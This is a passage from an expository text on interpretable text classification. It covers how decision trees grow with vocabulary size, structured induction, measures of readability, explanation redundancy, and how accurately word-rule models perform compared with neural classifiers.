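ID3 has to stop splitting a group of texts when they all contain the same vocabulary words. This happens often with a small vocabulary but rarely with one of 10,000 words, so ID3 can keep adding splits until a mislabeled training text has a leaf to itself.

### Whether a smaller vocabulary helps

The obvious remedy is to remove most of the words before growing the tree. *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization*, by Yang and Pedersen (1997), compared several ways of choosing which words to keep. On Reuters news stories, removing the words with the lowest information gain, up to 98% of the vocabulary, improved the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts.

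Yang and Pedersen found that keeping the words that occurred in the most texts worked about as well as keeping those with the highest information gain, and it takes much less computation. The two measures were strongly correlated, which makes sense because rare words cannot have a high gain. Mutual information did relatively poorly, partly because it favoured rare words.

Their result does not carry over directly to decision trees, but Joachims tested C4.5 with the full vocabulary and with only the best 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 words by information gain. On the Reuters stories, C4.5 did best with 1,000 words, about a tenth of the total. On a collection of medical abstracts with 15,561 different words, it overfitted heavily with more than 500, learning accidental patterns in the training texts. He didn't try fewer than 500 words, so a smaller vocabulary might have worked better.

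Removing words did not help every method, since naive Bayes did best on the Reuters stories with all 9,962 words. This is consistent with the majority-vote calculation, because a method that adds up evidence can use thousands of weak words, while a tree classifies each story using only the words on one path to a leaf. Low-ranked words can therefore be informative and still make a tree worse.

People usually select words for a text classifier to make it faster or more accurate. Forman (2003) calls good selection essential for both reasons in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification*, which compares twelve selection methods on 229 classification problems. A readable baseline also needs small trees. Joachims reported how well C4.5 classified texts but not how large its trees were, so his experiments do not show how tree size changes with vocabulary size.

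The tree need not grow steadily with the vocabulary. More words give ID3 more ways to keep growing the tree, but an added word can also provide a better test that makes the tree shorter. Deleting *not* from the original eight reviews increased the tree from two tests to five.

A smaller vocabulary reduces the number of chance splits. With 300 irrelevant words, only about seven would occur in exactly two texts with the same label, compared with 220 for 10,000 words. Removing rare words also shortens the chains, although the tree then misses the texts that only those words would have identified. But a smaller vocabulary does little to solve the other problems, since two words were enough to make the tree repeat a question and 21 were enough to require 705,432 leaves.

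### Chess experts and structured induction

The builders of the first ID3 trees had this problem in chess, even though the vocabularies there were much smaller than those of text. Gaines recounts Donald Michie's description of a tree that ID3 grew for an endgame from a complete set of positions. The tree was entirely correct and efficient to run, but chess experts could not understand it, and Michie called the result "just a total blackout".

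Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, tried to solve the problem by dividing the task into parts, which he called structured induction. His main test was a chess endgame in which White has a king and a pawn one square from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. With White to move, the endgame has 209,718 legal positions, and the task is to decide whether White wins from each one.

People with some knowledge of the game first broke this question into smaller ones, such as whether Black can delay the promotion. They broke some of those down further, until a handful of simple features could answer each one. No part could use more than seven features. ID3 then grew a separate tree for each part from examples, starting with the simplest parts. Trees higher up treated the answers of the lower trees as ordinary yes-or-no features. The top tree, put into words, is:

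```
if White can safely capture the rook: won
else if Black has a simple way to delay promotion: not won
else if a black piece controls the promotion square: not won
else if White is in stalemate: not won
else if Black has a good delayed skewer: not won
else: won
```

A skewer is an attack that forces one piece to move and exposes another behind it. The question about a simple delay has its own tree of five questions, four of which lead to further trees. A reader who wants only the general strategy can stop at the top level.

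The complete structured solution had nine trees with a total of 108 nodes. Shapiro also gave ID3 all 36 basic features at once and grew 50 single trees, each correct on every position, which averaged 95.6 nodes. The structured solution was slightly larger, so any gain in readability came from dividing it into small parts with a meaning in chess.

The structure also let ID3 learn from fewer examples. ID3 needed 61 examples to grow the nine trees, but about 175 to grow a correct single tree. When Shapiro gave it the same 61 examples without the structure, the trees averaged 154 nodes and were right on only 72% of positions, compared with 62% for always answering "won".

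Shapiro judged the readability of the trees himself and did not test it on other readers. But their development gives some practical evidence that people could understand them. After about four weeks, the trees were wrong on 1,918 positions. The chess master Danny Kopec then supplied new examples chosen to expose mistakes, and several rounds of corrections reduced the number to 15. Fixing those took less than two hours with the help of a program that explained each decision in words.

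But Gaines found even the nine small trees fairly difficult to understand. He replaced them with defaults and exceptions, then applied the same method to the original problem without the experts' division into parts. The result was about as simple as the version that used their division. This suggests that some of the difficulty came from the tree format, and that people do not always have to divide up the problem by hand. However, Gaines too relied on his own judgement of what was readable, and he left the rarest exceptions for chess experts to examine.

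The same approach could be used for text. One small tree could detect complaints about boredom from words such as *dull* and *tedious*, another could detect praise for the acting, and a top tree could combine their answers. The top tree would then need only one question for each group of synonyms. Each concept's tree would also appear only once, however many branches of the top tree used its answer.

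Grouping can even help with a majority vote. One way is to divide the 21 words into seven groups of three, take a majority vote in each, and then take a majority vote of the seven results. The seven small trees have 6 leaves each and the tree that combines their results has 70, for a total of 112. If each word again occurs independently in half of the texts, this method gives the same result as the full vote on 86% of texts. The single tree over eleven words had 924 leaves and matched the full vote on only 77%.

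The main drawback is the work of choosing the groups and finding examples for each. In chess, an expert can say whether a position contains a skewer, and a computer can check whether White wins. Deciding whether a review complains about boredom takes more judgement, and someone would have to label training texts for that question as well as for the final one. A reader of the top tree would also have to trust that each part detects what it is named for. If the boredom tree fires on "never dull", the top tree will mislead the reader even though it looks clear.

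## Measuring whether a person can read a rule model

Decision trees range from ones with three questions, which anyone can read, to ones with 705,432 leaves, which nobody can. To compare the sizes in between, researchers count the parts of a model, work out how many conditions each decision depends on, or test how well people can read the model.

### Counting the parts of a tree

The tree that labels a review positive if it contains both *not* and *bad*, or both *must* and *see*, is small enough to measure by hand. Here it is again, with a letter for each leaf:

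```
if "not" occurs:
    if "bad" occurs: positive (A)
    else:
        if "must" occurs:
            if "see" occurs: positive (B)
            else: negative (C)
        else: negative (D)
else:
    if "must" occurs:
        if "see" occurs: positive (E)
        else: negative (F)
    else: negative (G)
```

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 7 |
| Depth (questions on the longest path) | 4 |
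| Average path length, counting each leaf once | 3 |
| Distinct words | 4 |
| Conditions needed to justify one decision | 2 |

The last measure is the smallest number of answers on a path that guarantee its label, whatever other words the text contains.

The average path length can also weight each leaf by the share of texts that reach it, which better reflects a reader's work. If each of the four words occurs independently in 10% of reviews, the weighted average is only 2.2 questions, because 81% of reviews contain neither *not* nor *must* and reach leaf G after two questions.

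These measures can rank models very differently. The chain that identifies 90% of negative reviews has a depth of 230. The exact tree for a 21-word majority vote is far harder to read, although its depth is only 21.

Counting questions is also misleading if some questions are harder than others. In *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, Good, Kovach and colleagues grew trees whose questions compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. On a breast cancer dataset, these trees averaged 1.3 questions and 97.2% accuracy, while ordinary trees averaged 13 questions and 93.5%. Each weighted-sum question is itself a scorecard, so the reader answers fewer questions but has more to work out for each one.

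### Explanation size

*Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring a path's explanation size, the number of different features it tests. If a path tests whether *bad* occurs at least once and later whether it occurs at least three times, its explanation size is 1, because a reader can combine the two results into a single statement about *bad*. In one of the paper's examples, two trees of the same size each have a leaf that covers about 11,500 training examples. Describing that leaf takes conditions on three features in one tree but only a range for one feature in the other.

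A tree with short explanations could in principle have to be very deep, because it might keep returning to the same few features. Souza and colleagues proved a limit on this. For any set of *n* training examples that a tree can classify perfectly, some tree does so with the smallest possible maximum explanation size and a depth of at most

```
2d + log₂(n)
```

where *d* is the depth of the shallowest perfect tree. With 1,024 examples and a *d* of 8, the limit is 26 questions. They proved a similar result for averages, and also showed that some datasets have no tree that is best on both measures. The guarantee says nothing about accuracy on new examples.

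Finding the tree in this proof could take too long, so they also designed a faster algorithm. On both measures, its trees are worse than the best possible by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of *n*. In their experiments, the algorithm slightly favoured questions about features already used on the path. On 20 datasets with a depth limit of 6, the average explanation size was 2.93, compared with 3.97 for CART, the algorithm behind the Apple tweet tree. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 82.3% and 82.2%. Results varied by dataset, and on one for recognising letters, explanations were shorter but accuracy fell from 47.9% to 44.9%.

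When a tree's features record only whether a word is present, explanation size tells the reader nothing beyond path length, because a path never needs to test the same word twice. Explanation size becomes useful when the tree tests how often words occur, because a path can then test the same word more than once.

### Conditions that a decision does not need

A path can also test words that make no difference to its label. The review "A must see, and not just for fans" reaches leaf B of the example tree by meeting four conditions: *not* occurs, *bad* does not occur, *must* occurs and *see* occurs. The last two are enough, since the tree labels any review with both *must* and *see* as positive.

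Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, worked through a tree with exactly this structure. Their method looks at every leaf with the opposite label and asks which conditions on the path rule it out. For leaf B, the result is:

| Negative leaf | Conditions on B's path that rule it out |
|---|---|
| C | *see* occurs |
| D | *must* occurs |
| F | *not* occurs, *see* occurs |
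| G | *not* occurs, *must* occurs |

Only the condition about *see* rules out leaf C, and only the one about *must* rules out leaf D, so the decision needs both. Together they also rule out F and G, which makes the conditions about *not* and *bad* unnecessary.

The same check on the other leaves shows that two conditions are enough to justify each decision in the tree. Five of the seven paths contain at least one unnecessary condition. For the three positive leaves, the remaining conditions are the two rules the tree was built from, so here the check recovers the shorter rule set.

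The difference can be much larger. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved that if a classifier gives a label whenever any one of *m* features is present, every exact tree for it has a path with *m* conditions where one is enough. In the small Apple tweet tree, for example, a tweet that reaches the third negative leaf contains *wtf* but not *freak* or *hate*, and *wtf* alone justifies the label. In a chain of 230 negative words, the last negative leaf has 230 conditions, and one of them is enough to justify the label.

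Unneeded conditions are common. In the 2020 experiments, they appeared on an average of 32% of paths in trees from one program, run with a depth limit of 6, and 47% in trees from another, run without a limit. The dataset closest to text was Spambase, which describes emails mainly by how often certain words occur. On Spambase, the depth-limited tree had 32 leaves and 75% accuracy, and 37% of its paths had unneeded conditions. The other tree was more accurate, at 91%, but it had 72 leaves, and 76% of its paths had unneeded conditions. On those paths, an average of about a quarter of the conditions were unneeded.

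A better search does not necessarily prevent unneeded conditions. Izza and colleagues found them on 55% to 75% of paths in published examples of trees optimised for both accuracy and small size. Removing them afterwards took well under a second per tree on average in the 2020 experiments.

Path length therefore overstates how much a reader needs to know to justify a decision. It is still the right measure of the work of finding the label, because a reader starting at the top of the tree doesn't yet know which answers will be irrelevant.

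### The cost of answering questions about a model

The check for unneeded conditions is fast because a tree lists all its leaves. A neural network has no such list. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is for a computer to answer several questions about different types of model with yes-or-no features:

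| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the text that changes its label? | fast | fast | hard |
| Does a given set of the text's features guarantee its label? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others give a positive label? | fast | hard | hard |

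"Fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no fast method exists if widely believed conjectures in computer science are true. The results for trees also cover decision diagrams, in which branches can rejoin.

Counting is easy for a tree because each leaf covers a known share of the combinations. In the example tree, the positive leaves A, B and E cover 1/4, 1/16 and 1/8 of them, so 7 of the 16 combinations are positive. A scorecard has no leaves to add up, but its smallest sufficient set is easy to find. In the earlier scorecard, a review needs a sum of at least 0 to be positive. If *waste* (−3) occurs, adding *superb* (+2) only raises the sum to −1, so *waste* alone guarantees a negative label. In general, a computer can add features to the set, starting with those that push the sum furthest towards the label, until the remaining features can't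 change the label.

The fast method for trees finds a set of conditions from which none can be removed, but a different set may be smaller, so the method does not conflict with the table. In one example from the 2020 paper, the same decision has one such set with two conditions and another with three.

These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't show whether trees or linear models are easier. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. One reason for caution is that the amount of computation depends on the size of the model, so even a fast method needs many steps on a tree as large as the one for the majority vote. Another is that a calculation no person would attempt can take a computer only a second.

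### Experiments with readers

Souza and colleagues summarise three experiments on which rule models people find easiest to understand. In the first, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) had 100 computer science students compare pairs of classifiers, and the students found decision trees more understandable than rules.

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) instead found that business students could interpret decision tables more easily than decision trees or if-then rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the label for each. The students had no experience with any of these formats, so the result may not hold for people who use them regularly.

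Piltaver and colleagues (2016) studied what makes one decision tree easier to use than another. They gave a 98-question survey to 69 people, who had to classify examples, explain decisions, check statements about the data and discover patterns. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question had one of the largest and most consistent effects. People also preferred trees that dealt with the most common cases near the top.

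The finding about depth suggests that a large tree can be usable if most texts reach a leaf quickly. It supports reporting the average path length over real texts as well as the number of leaves. But it does not establish a maximum size, because depth can strongly affect difficulty without there being a point at which people suddenly fail. The person building the tree therefore chooses the depth limit, such as 3 or 6, and that limit needs its own test with readers.

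The results for tables apply to text only when the vocabulary is tiny. A full table has 16 combinations for four words and over two million for 21. Merging combinations with the same label shortens the table, but a majority vote would still need a very long one.

Depth may matter even more for text than for tabular data. A person can find a loan applicant's income in one place, but has to scan a whole review to check that *tedious* does not occur. A path with ten "no" answers requires scanning the review ten times or looking for ten words at once. However, readers already know what the words mean, which is not true of many technical measurements.

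Text also makes it easier to overestimate how well people understand a model. A person can usually tell whether a review is positive by reading it. If the model is right about most of the test reviews, someone who ignores the model will still predict most of its labels correctly.

### Whether trees are readable in themselves

Lipton argues that no type of model, including trees, rules and linear models, is interpretable in itself. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model, but human abilities are limited enough that a sufficiently deep tree exceeds any reasonable limit. The 21-word vote shows how a compact network could be more transparent than such a tree, since a single artificial neuron can compute the vote in the same way as a scorecard.

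Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, agrees that only small trees are readable and tries to explain why. He contrasts trees with linear models, in which each input has the same effect on the total everywhere, so a reader who learns its effect in one case knows it in all cases. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions, and knowing what happens in one region doesn't help the reader predict what happens in another. In the tree for the nine reviews, for example, *not* has opposite effects on the two branches. The reader therefore has to understand how the whole tree divides the texts, which is feasible only if it has few branches.

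Räz identifies four things that affect readability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the complexity of each input's effect, and the interactions between inputs. Neural networks are usually hard to read in all four respects. Yes-or-no word features keep each input's effect simple, but the other three factors can still make a rule model hard to read. A small tree can be readable even with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, because the reader can ignore every word it doesn't test.

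Lipton called interpretability ill-defined, partly because people use the word for different properties. Räz replies that there can be several ways to understand a model without the idea being unclear, just as there are many ways to prove a theorem. Räz treats readability as a matter of degree, which doesn't require an exact cutoff for what counts as a small tree. This is reasonable as a definition, but anyone building a baseline still has to choose a size limit. Räz also deals only with understanding what a model computes, not how the model relates to the world.

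Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that this relation is the main difficulty. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret, but the mathematics would be the same if random strings replaced the names. He thinks interpretability is about connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and that this is as hard for a diagram with no names as for a neural network.

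One commenter in the discussion accepted the main point but called the title too strong. A model that needs 5 unnamed parts for a task is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but if the two need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. Another commenter doubted that alternatives to neural networks would usually be much smaller, arguing that a model can be much simpler only if people already understand the process well or the data are so noisy that there is little more to learn.

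The objection is weaker when the rules test for single words. If the example tree tested for *w1*, *w2*, *w3* and *w4* instead of real words, a person told which ones occur in a text could still work out its label by hand. The person could not judge whether the rules made sense, but restoring the words would fix that. Those names are certain to be accurate because the program checks for the words themselves, such as *not* and *bad*.

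Wentworth's argument applies much more strongly when another model answers a question such as "does the review complain about boredom?", because the question may not match what that model detects. Even single-word tests can mislead a reader about why they work. For example, *waste* may occur in a review that says the film is not a waste of time.

### How to report readability

No single number covers the size of a model, the work needed to use it and the meaning of its parts. A useful report on a readable baseline would include the following steps:

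1. **Print the model.** If it is too long to print, give its full size and don't call it simulatable. State whether each question tests one word, a list of words, a count or the output of another model.
2. **Give several measures of size.** For a tree, these are the number of leaves, depth, distinct words and average path length on new texts. For a rule set, they are the number of rules, the total number of conditions and the length of the longest rule. For a scorecard, give the number of non-zero weights.
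3. **Remove unneeded conditions.** Report the average and maximum number of conditions that a decision needs, next to the original path lengths.
4. **Test it on people who didn't build it.** Give them the model and some new texts, and ask which label the model will assign and what change to the text would alter it. Record their accuracy and the time they take. About half the texts should be ones the model gets wrong, so that simply reading the text is not enough to do well. Some should also reach the deepest leaves.
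5. **Allow for a small sample.** If people predict the model's label correctly on 20 out of 20 texts, their true error rate could still be as high as 14%, since someone with that error rate has a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.
6. **Check the names.** If a question has a name such as "complains about boredom", have people judge a sample of texts where the answer was yes and a sample where it was no.
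7. **Repeat the measurements at several sizes.** Give the accuracy of each version as well, so that others can see how much accuracy each increase in size buys and choose their own limit.

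## Comparing the accuracy of word rules and neural classifiers

Neural classifiers are usually more accurate than word rules, but published gaps range from less than 1 percentage point to more than 25. The size of the gap depends on both the task and how researchers ran the comparison.

### What a fair comparison requires

Both models have to learn from the same texts and label the same test texts. No text should be in both sets, but copies are easy to overlook. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) found that, after an ordinary random split of a popular collection of real and fake news articles, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification* (Suvanto, 2025) points out that a language model's original training data may also include public test sets. Using test texts newer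 than the language model avoids this.

A fair comparison also requires putting equal effort into both models. Peshavariya and Nahar (2026), in *Empirical Benchmarking of Traditional Machine Learning and DistilBERT-Based Zero-Shot Hierarchical Sentiment Analysis*, trained several models to tell positive tweets from negative ones. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 84.4% accuracy. A linear support vector machine, which learns a scorecard by choosing weights to separate the two labels as widely as possible, reached 81.5%. Equal tuning might have narrowed this gap, since the support vector machine ran with default settings while DistilBERT had a customised training schedule. Logistic regression, another way to learn a scorecard, was at a bigger disadvantage because the training program derived the model's final weights from only 50,000 of the 200,000 training tweets.

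A comparison should include the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. One test in *ACT* was to predict from short profiles which customers would leave a bank. The best word tree was 80.7% accurate, but about 80.5% of the customers stayed, so predicting that everyone would stay would have been almost as accurate.

A fair comparison also uses the same measure for both models. *An Efficient Classification Model for Cyber Text* (Hossen, Borshon and Badrudduza, 2025) reports an F1 of 96.6 for a decision tree that detects spam text messages and an accuracy of 99.0% for a neural model. The difference between these two numbers is not the gap in either F1 or accuracy.

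A small tree uses only a few words and ignores their order, so comparing it directly with a neural network mixes the effects of these two limitations. A linear model over the full vocabulary helps separate them, because it can add up evidence from thousands of words but still ignores their order. The difference in accuracy between the tree and the linear model is roughly the accuracy lost by using a small tree, while the difference between the linear model and the neural network is roughly the accuracy gained from word order, context and whatever the network learned before fine-tuning.

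Small gaps in accuracy can arise by chance. When two models label the same test texts, only the texts that exactly one of them gets right can show which is more accurate. Verma's two best linear models had 19 such articles out of 7,766. One model classified 11 of them correctly and the other classified the remaining 8 correctly. Two equally good models would split 19 articles at least this unevenly 65% of the time. Neural networks also vary between training runs, so one run is not enough to judge their accuracy. Verma's five runs of DistilBERT had almost identical scores on familiar topics but differed much more on new ones.

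Finally, the test should include texts from another source. A random split only measures how well the models handle more texts from the same collection, which may have peculiarities that other texts lack.

### Early comparisons

An early comparison of ID3 with a neural network used letters instead of words as input. In *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping*, Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri (1995) trained both to pronounce English words. Both were trained to predict one of 54 sounds and one of six stress marks for each letter, using that letter and the three on either side of it. Each answer was coded as 26 yes-or-no outputs. ID3 grew a separate tree for each output, while one network learned all 26 through backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors.

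Backpropagation normally relies on the user to choose the size of the network and when to stop training. To do this without looking at the test words, Dietterich and colleagues set aside 200 of their 1,000 training words and tried eight sizes with four random starting points each. They then trained the best network on all 1,000 words. On 1,000 new words, the results were:

| Share correct | ID3 | Backpropagation |
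|---|---|---|
| Individual outputs | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| Letters (sound and stress) | 65.6% | 70.6% |
| Whole words | 9.6% | 13.6% |

A gap of 0.6 points on the individual outputs became 5 points on letters, because errors accumulate. Even if each output were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all 26 would be right only 77% of the time (0.99²⁶), and a seven-letter word 16% of the time. The network got 873 letters right that ID3 got wrong, but missed 512 that ID3 got right.

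Dietterich and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap:

- ID3 was overfitting the training words.
- The network learned better because its 26 outputs shared the same internal units.
- The network captured statistical information that ID3 did not.

They concluded that only the last explanation was correct. Adding a simple statistical learning procedure to ID3 made it closely match the network. An earlier version, *A Comparative Study of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping* (1990), reported more cautiously that the improved ID3 approached the network's performance without matching it. By either account, most of the gap came from information that ID3 was not using but could use after a change to the algorithm.

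They also found that the same outputs tended to be easy or difficult for both ID3 and the network. For similar problems, they advised running ID3 first because it was much quicker and easier to use. If it was not accurate enough, its results would still help to predict how well a network would do.

By 1998, researchers had tried decision trees, neural networks and rule learners on whole texts, according to the survey of earlier work in *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization* (1998). Joachims compared C4.5 with support vector machines, including versions that go beyond a simple scorecard by taking combinations of words into account. His measure was the breakeven point, the score at which the share of a model's alarms that are correct equals the share of the relevant texts that it catches. On medical abstracts, C4.5 scored 50.0 and the best support vector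 machine 66.0. On Reuters news stories, the difference depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | C4.5 | Nine versions of the support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 87.7 | 83.9 to 86.5 |
| Wheat | 85.5 | 83.1 to 85.9 |
| Trade | 59.2 | 69.2 to 78.0 |
| Interest | 49.1 | 63.3 to 76.2 |

A likely reason is that a story about corn nearly always contains the word *corn*, and few other stories do. The word *interest* also appears in stories about companies taking an interest in each other, so a classifier needs more evidence to tell whether a story is about interest rates. Poor tuning of C4.5 cannot explain the gap, because Joachims reported its results with the vocabulary size that did best on the test stories, which should have made them look better.

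Adding up many words had a similar advantage on the film reviews of Pang and colleagues, where the full-vocabulary model was 14 points more accurate than their fourteen-item list. These experiments compared simple models only with each other, so they measured how much accuracy is lost by using few words, but not how much a modern language model would add.

### Star ratings and film reviews

Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested how well several models could predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text. They took 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, split evenly across ratings of one to five stars, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The models included VADER, a fixed set of words and rules for judging sentiment on social media. They also included logistic regression, naive Bayes, a support vector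 machine, a neural network with two hidden layers, and a version of BERT already fine-tuned on product reviews.

The study gave each model an interpretability score, with higher scores for less interpretable models. Twenty experts rated the models from 1 to 5 for simplicity, transparency and explainability. Each rating counted for 20% of the score and the number of parameters for 40%, after each was divided by the highest value for any model. VADER scored 0.20, logistic regression 0.22, the neural network 0.57 and BERT 1.00. The method of turning words into numbers added between 0.25 and 0.75. If one model used another's output, their scores were added together. For example, logistic regression using adjusted word counts (0.50) and BERT's predicted rating scored 0.22 + 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.72.

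These are some of the accuracies, with adjusted word counts as the input for logistic regression and the neural network:

| Product category | VADER | Logistic regression | Neural network | BERT | Logistic regression with BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 28.8% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Office products | 31.9% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 59.0% |
| Automotive | 27.9% | 49.9% | 48.1% | 55.1% | 54.6% |
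| Video games | 24.9% | 50.2% | 51.6% | 53.5% | 54.3% |

Accuracy generally rose as the models became less readable, with several exceptions. The neural network was less accurate than logistic regression on automotive reviews. When both models were also given BERT's rating, logistic regression was more accurate in all four categories. The accuracy of naive Bayes fell to between 28% and 36% with Word2Vec, which represents each word's meaning as a list of numbers. Atrey and colleagues suggest this is because naive Bayes treats those numbers as independent when they are not.

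The score is a poor guide to whether a person could work through a model. It counts only 3 parameters for logistic regression, although a model with a large vocabulary has a weight for every word. The score therefore barely distinguishes a ten-word scorecard from one with thousands of words. At the two ends of the range, VADER was the only model designed for social media, and BERT had already learned from other product reviews. BERT's lead of 2 to 6 points over logistic regression therefore reflects more training data as well as a less readable model.

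A linear model can also benefit from more data. Suvanto and colleagues built a sentiment classifier that learns a weight for each word and short phrase and adds them up. Trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews, it labelled 89.5% of 25,000 test reviews correctly. They then learned a second set of weights from about 20 million texts from the film site Rotten Tomatoes. They averaged the weights for words and phrases in both sets and kept the new weights for those the original set lacked. Accuracy rose to 92.5%. The older methods they considered ranged from 87.3% to 91.2%, and the neural methods from 86.0% to 96.5%.

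The idea came from observing that the classifier was more accurate on reviews when it had weights for a larger share of their words and phrases. Other changes, such as adding parts of speech or giving less weight to plot descriptions, made little or no difference. A second classifier, which distinguishes transcribed speech from written text, reached 95.3% accuracy, less than 2 percentage points below DistilBERT.

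The classifier became more accurate, and its decisions could still be traced. Suvanto describes a positive review that the original classifier labelled negative, mostly because of one sentence complaining about the camera work, whose weights added up to −9.46. With the extra data, that sentence's total changed to −6.92, the other sentences' totals also changed, and the classifier labelled the review positive. A person can read parts of the classifier, but it has far too many weights to work through as a whole.

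### Trees and language models on the same texts

*ACT* used a language model to answer the questions in its decision trees. It also tested single decision trees based on words, larger rule-based models and fine-tuned language models on the same texts. The larger rule-based models included RuleFit, which combines many weighted if-then rules, and XGBoost, which adds up the results of 200 small trees. The fine-tuned models included RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Most of the datasets had 600 training texts and 600 test texts. The dataset on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot break its safety rules, had 923 training texts and 249 test texts.

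| Task | Single tree | RuleFit | XGBoost | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 92.7% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 92.8% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Tuberculosis or sinusitis | 78.8% | 80.2% | 83.0% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Customers leaving a bank | 63.2% | 63.0% | 56.7% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 66.8% | 75.2% | 76.2% | 90.2% | 92.7% |

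The single tree trailed the better language model by about 7 points on spam and jailbreaks, but by 26 points on film reviews. These figures slightly favour the trees, because each uses the depth that did best on the test texts. On film reviews, deepening the tree from two questions to five raised training accuracy from 68.2% to 76.2%, but test accuracy stayed at 66.8%.

The gap also depends on the amount of labelled data. BERT and RoBERTa had learned a great deal about English before they were trained on the 600 reviews, whereas the tree had to learn from those reviews that *tedious* and *dull* are both complaints. The Chalmers classifier reached 89.5% on IMDB with 20,000 training reviews, which suggests that a word model with enough data can recover much of the 26 points. A single tree may gain less. When the spam training set grew from 600 emails to 7,766, the best tree went from five questions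 deep to ten, but its accuracy rose only from 92.7% to 94.9%.

*ACT* has no linear word model to serve as the middle term. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) collects results for one, which uses adjusted word counts, alongside BERT. These figures come from several earlier papers, so the tuning may not have been equal:

| Dataset | Word counts | BERT | Gap in points |
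|---|---|---|---|
| News, 8 topics (R8) | 93.7% | 97.5% | 3.8 |
| News, 4 topics (AG News) | 89.6% | 94.8% | 5.1 |
| News, 52 topics (R52) | 87.0% | 94.3% | 7.3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.3% | 93.5% | 8.2 |
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 75.5% | 94.0% | 18.5 |

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

Word models do well when a text's words would reveal its label in any order. For example, readers could still recognise the message "URGENT! You have won a prize. Call now to claim." as spam if its words were shuffled. It contains five of the nine words that Hossen and colleagues list as the most influential in their tree for text-message spam: *call*, *txt*, *prize*, *guarantee*, *claim*, *won*, *urgent*, *tone* and *service*.

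A topic can have many telling words. A story about a central bank might mention *rates*, *inflation* or *lending*, and a small decision tree can test only a few of them. Grouping related words can help. *Clusters are All You Need* (2026) reports that a rule-based classifier using groups of related words taken from BERT came within 1% of a large version of BERT on the 52-topic news dataset. This suggests that much of the gap between word rules and neural classifiers on topics comes from the rules not recognising related words, rather than from ignoring word order.

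Sentiment is harder to classify, particularly in short texts. A long review usually repeats its opinion in different words, so a word model can misread one sentence and still get the label right. In a one-sentence text, no other sentence can make up for the mistake, which probably helps explain why the accuracy gap is more than twice as large on SST-2 as on IMDB.

*ACT* names negation, irony and rephrasing among the things that word trees handle badly. In the following examples, the words alone point to the wrong label or to none:

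- **Negation:** "The plot isn't clever, the jokes aren't funny and the cast can't save it." The most opinionated words, *clever* and *funny*, are compliments.
- **Sarcasm:** "A wonderful film for anyone who has always wanted to watch a man queue." The word *wonderful* is sincere in most reviews, and recognising the joke requires knowing that queuing is dull.
- **Implied toxicity:** "Some people should stick to cooking and leave the driving to us." The sentence is insulting, but none of its words is an insult.
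- **A quoted insult:** "My neighbour called me an idiot and I cried." The sentence contains an insult but isn't abusive.

Word pairs can catch some negations, but they do little for sarcasm or implied toxicity, where the meaning depends on the whole sentence and on knowledge of the world. Simple negation may matter less than it seems, because Pang and colleagues gained almost no accuracy by marking negated words in full reviews. None of the benchmarks above scores these kinds of text separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the accuracy gap.

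### Accuracy that comes from dataset artefacts

A dataset artefact is a pattern that predicts the label in one collection of texts but has little to do with the task. In Verma's fake news collection, the real articles all came from Reuters and the fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The name *Reuters* in brackets appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Each article also had a subject label, such as *worldnews*, and no subject appeared in both groups. A classifier that used only the subject label got every test article right.

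Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, but this lowered the F1 of a logistic regression model only from 99.4 to 98.1, because the model had learned to recognise publishers' styles. The words it weighted most heavily as signs of a real article included *said* and the days of the week, which are typical of news agency reports. Its strongest signs of a fake article included *video*, *image* and *getty*, from the picture credits on websites. These styles were hard to remove, and the model still had an F1 of 92.6 without its 1,000 most influential words.

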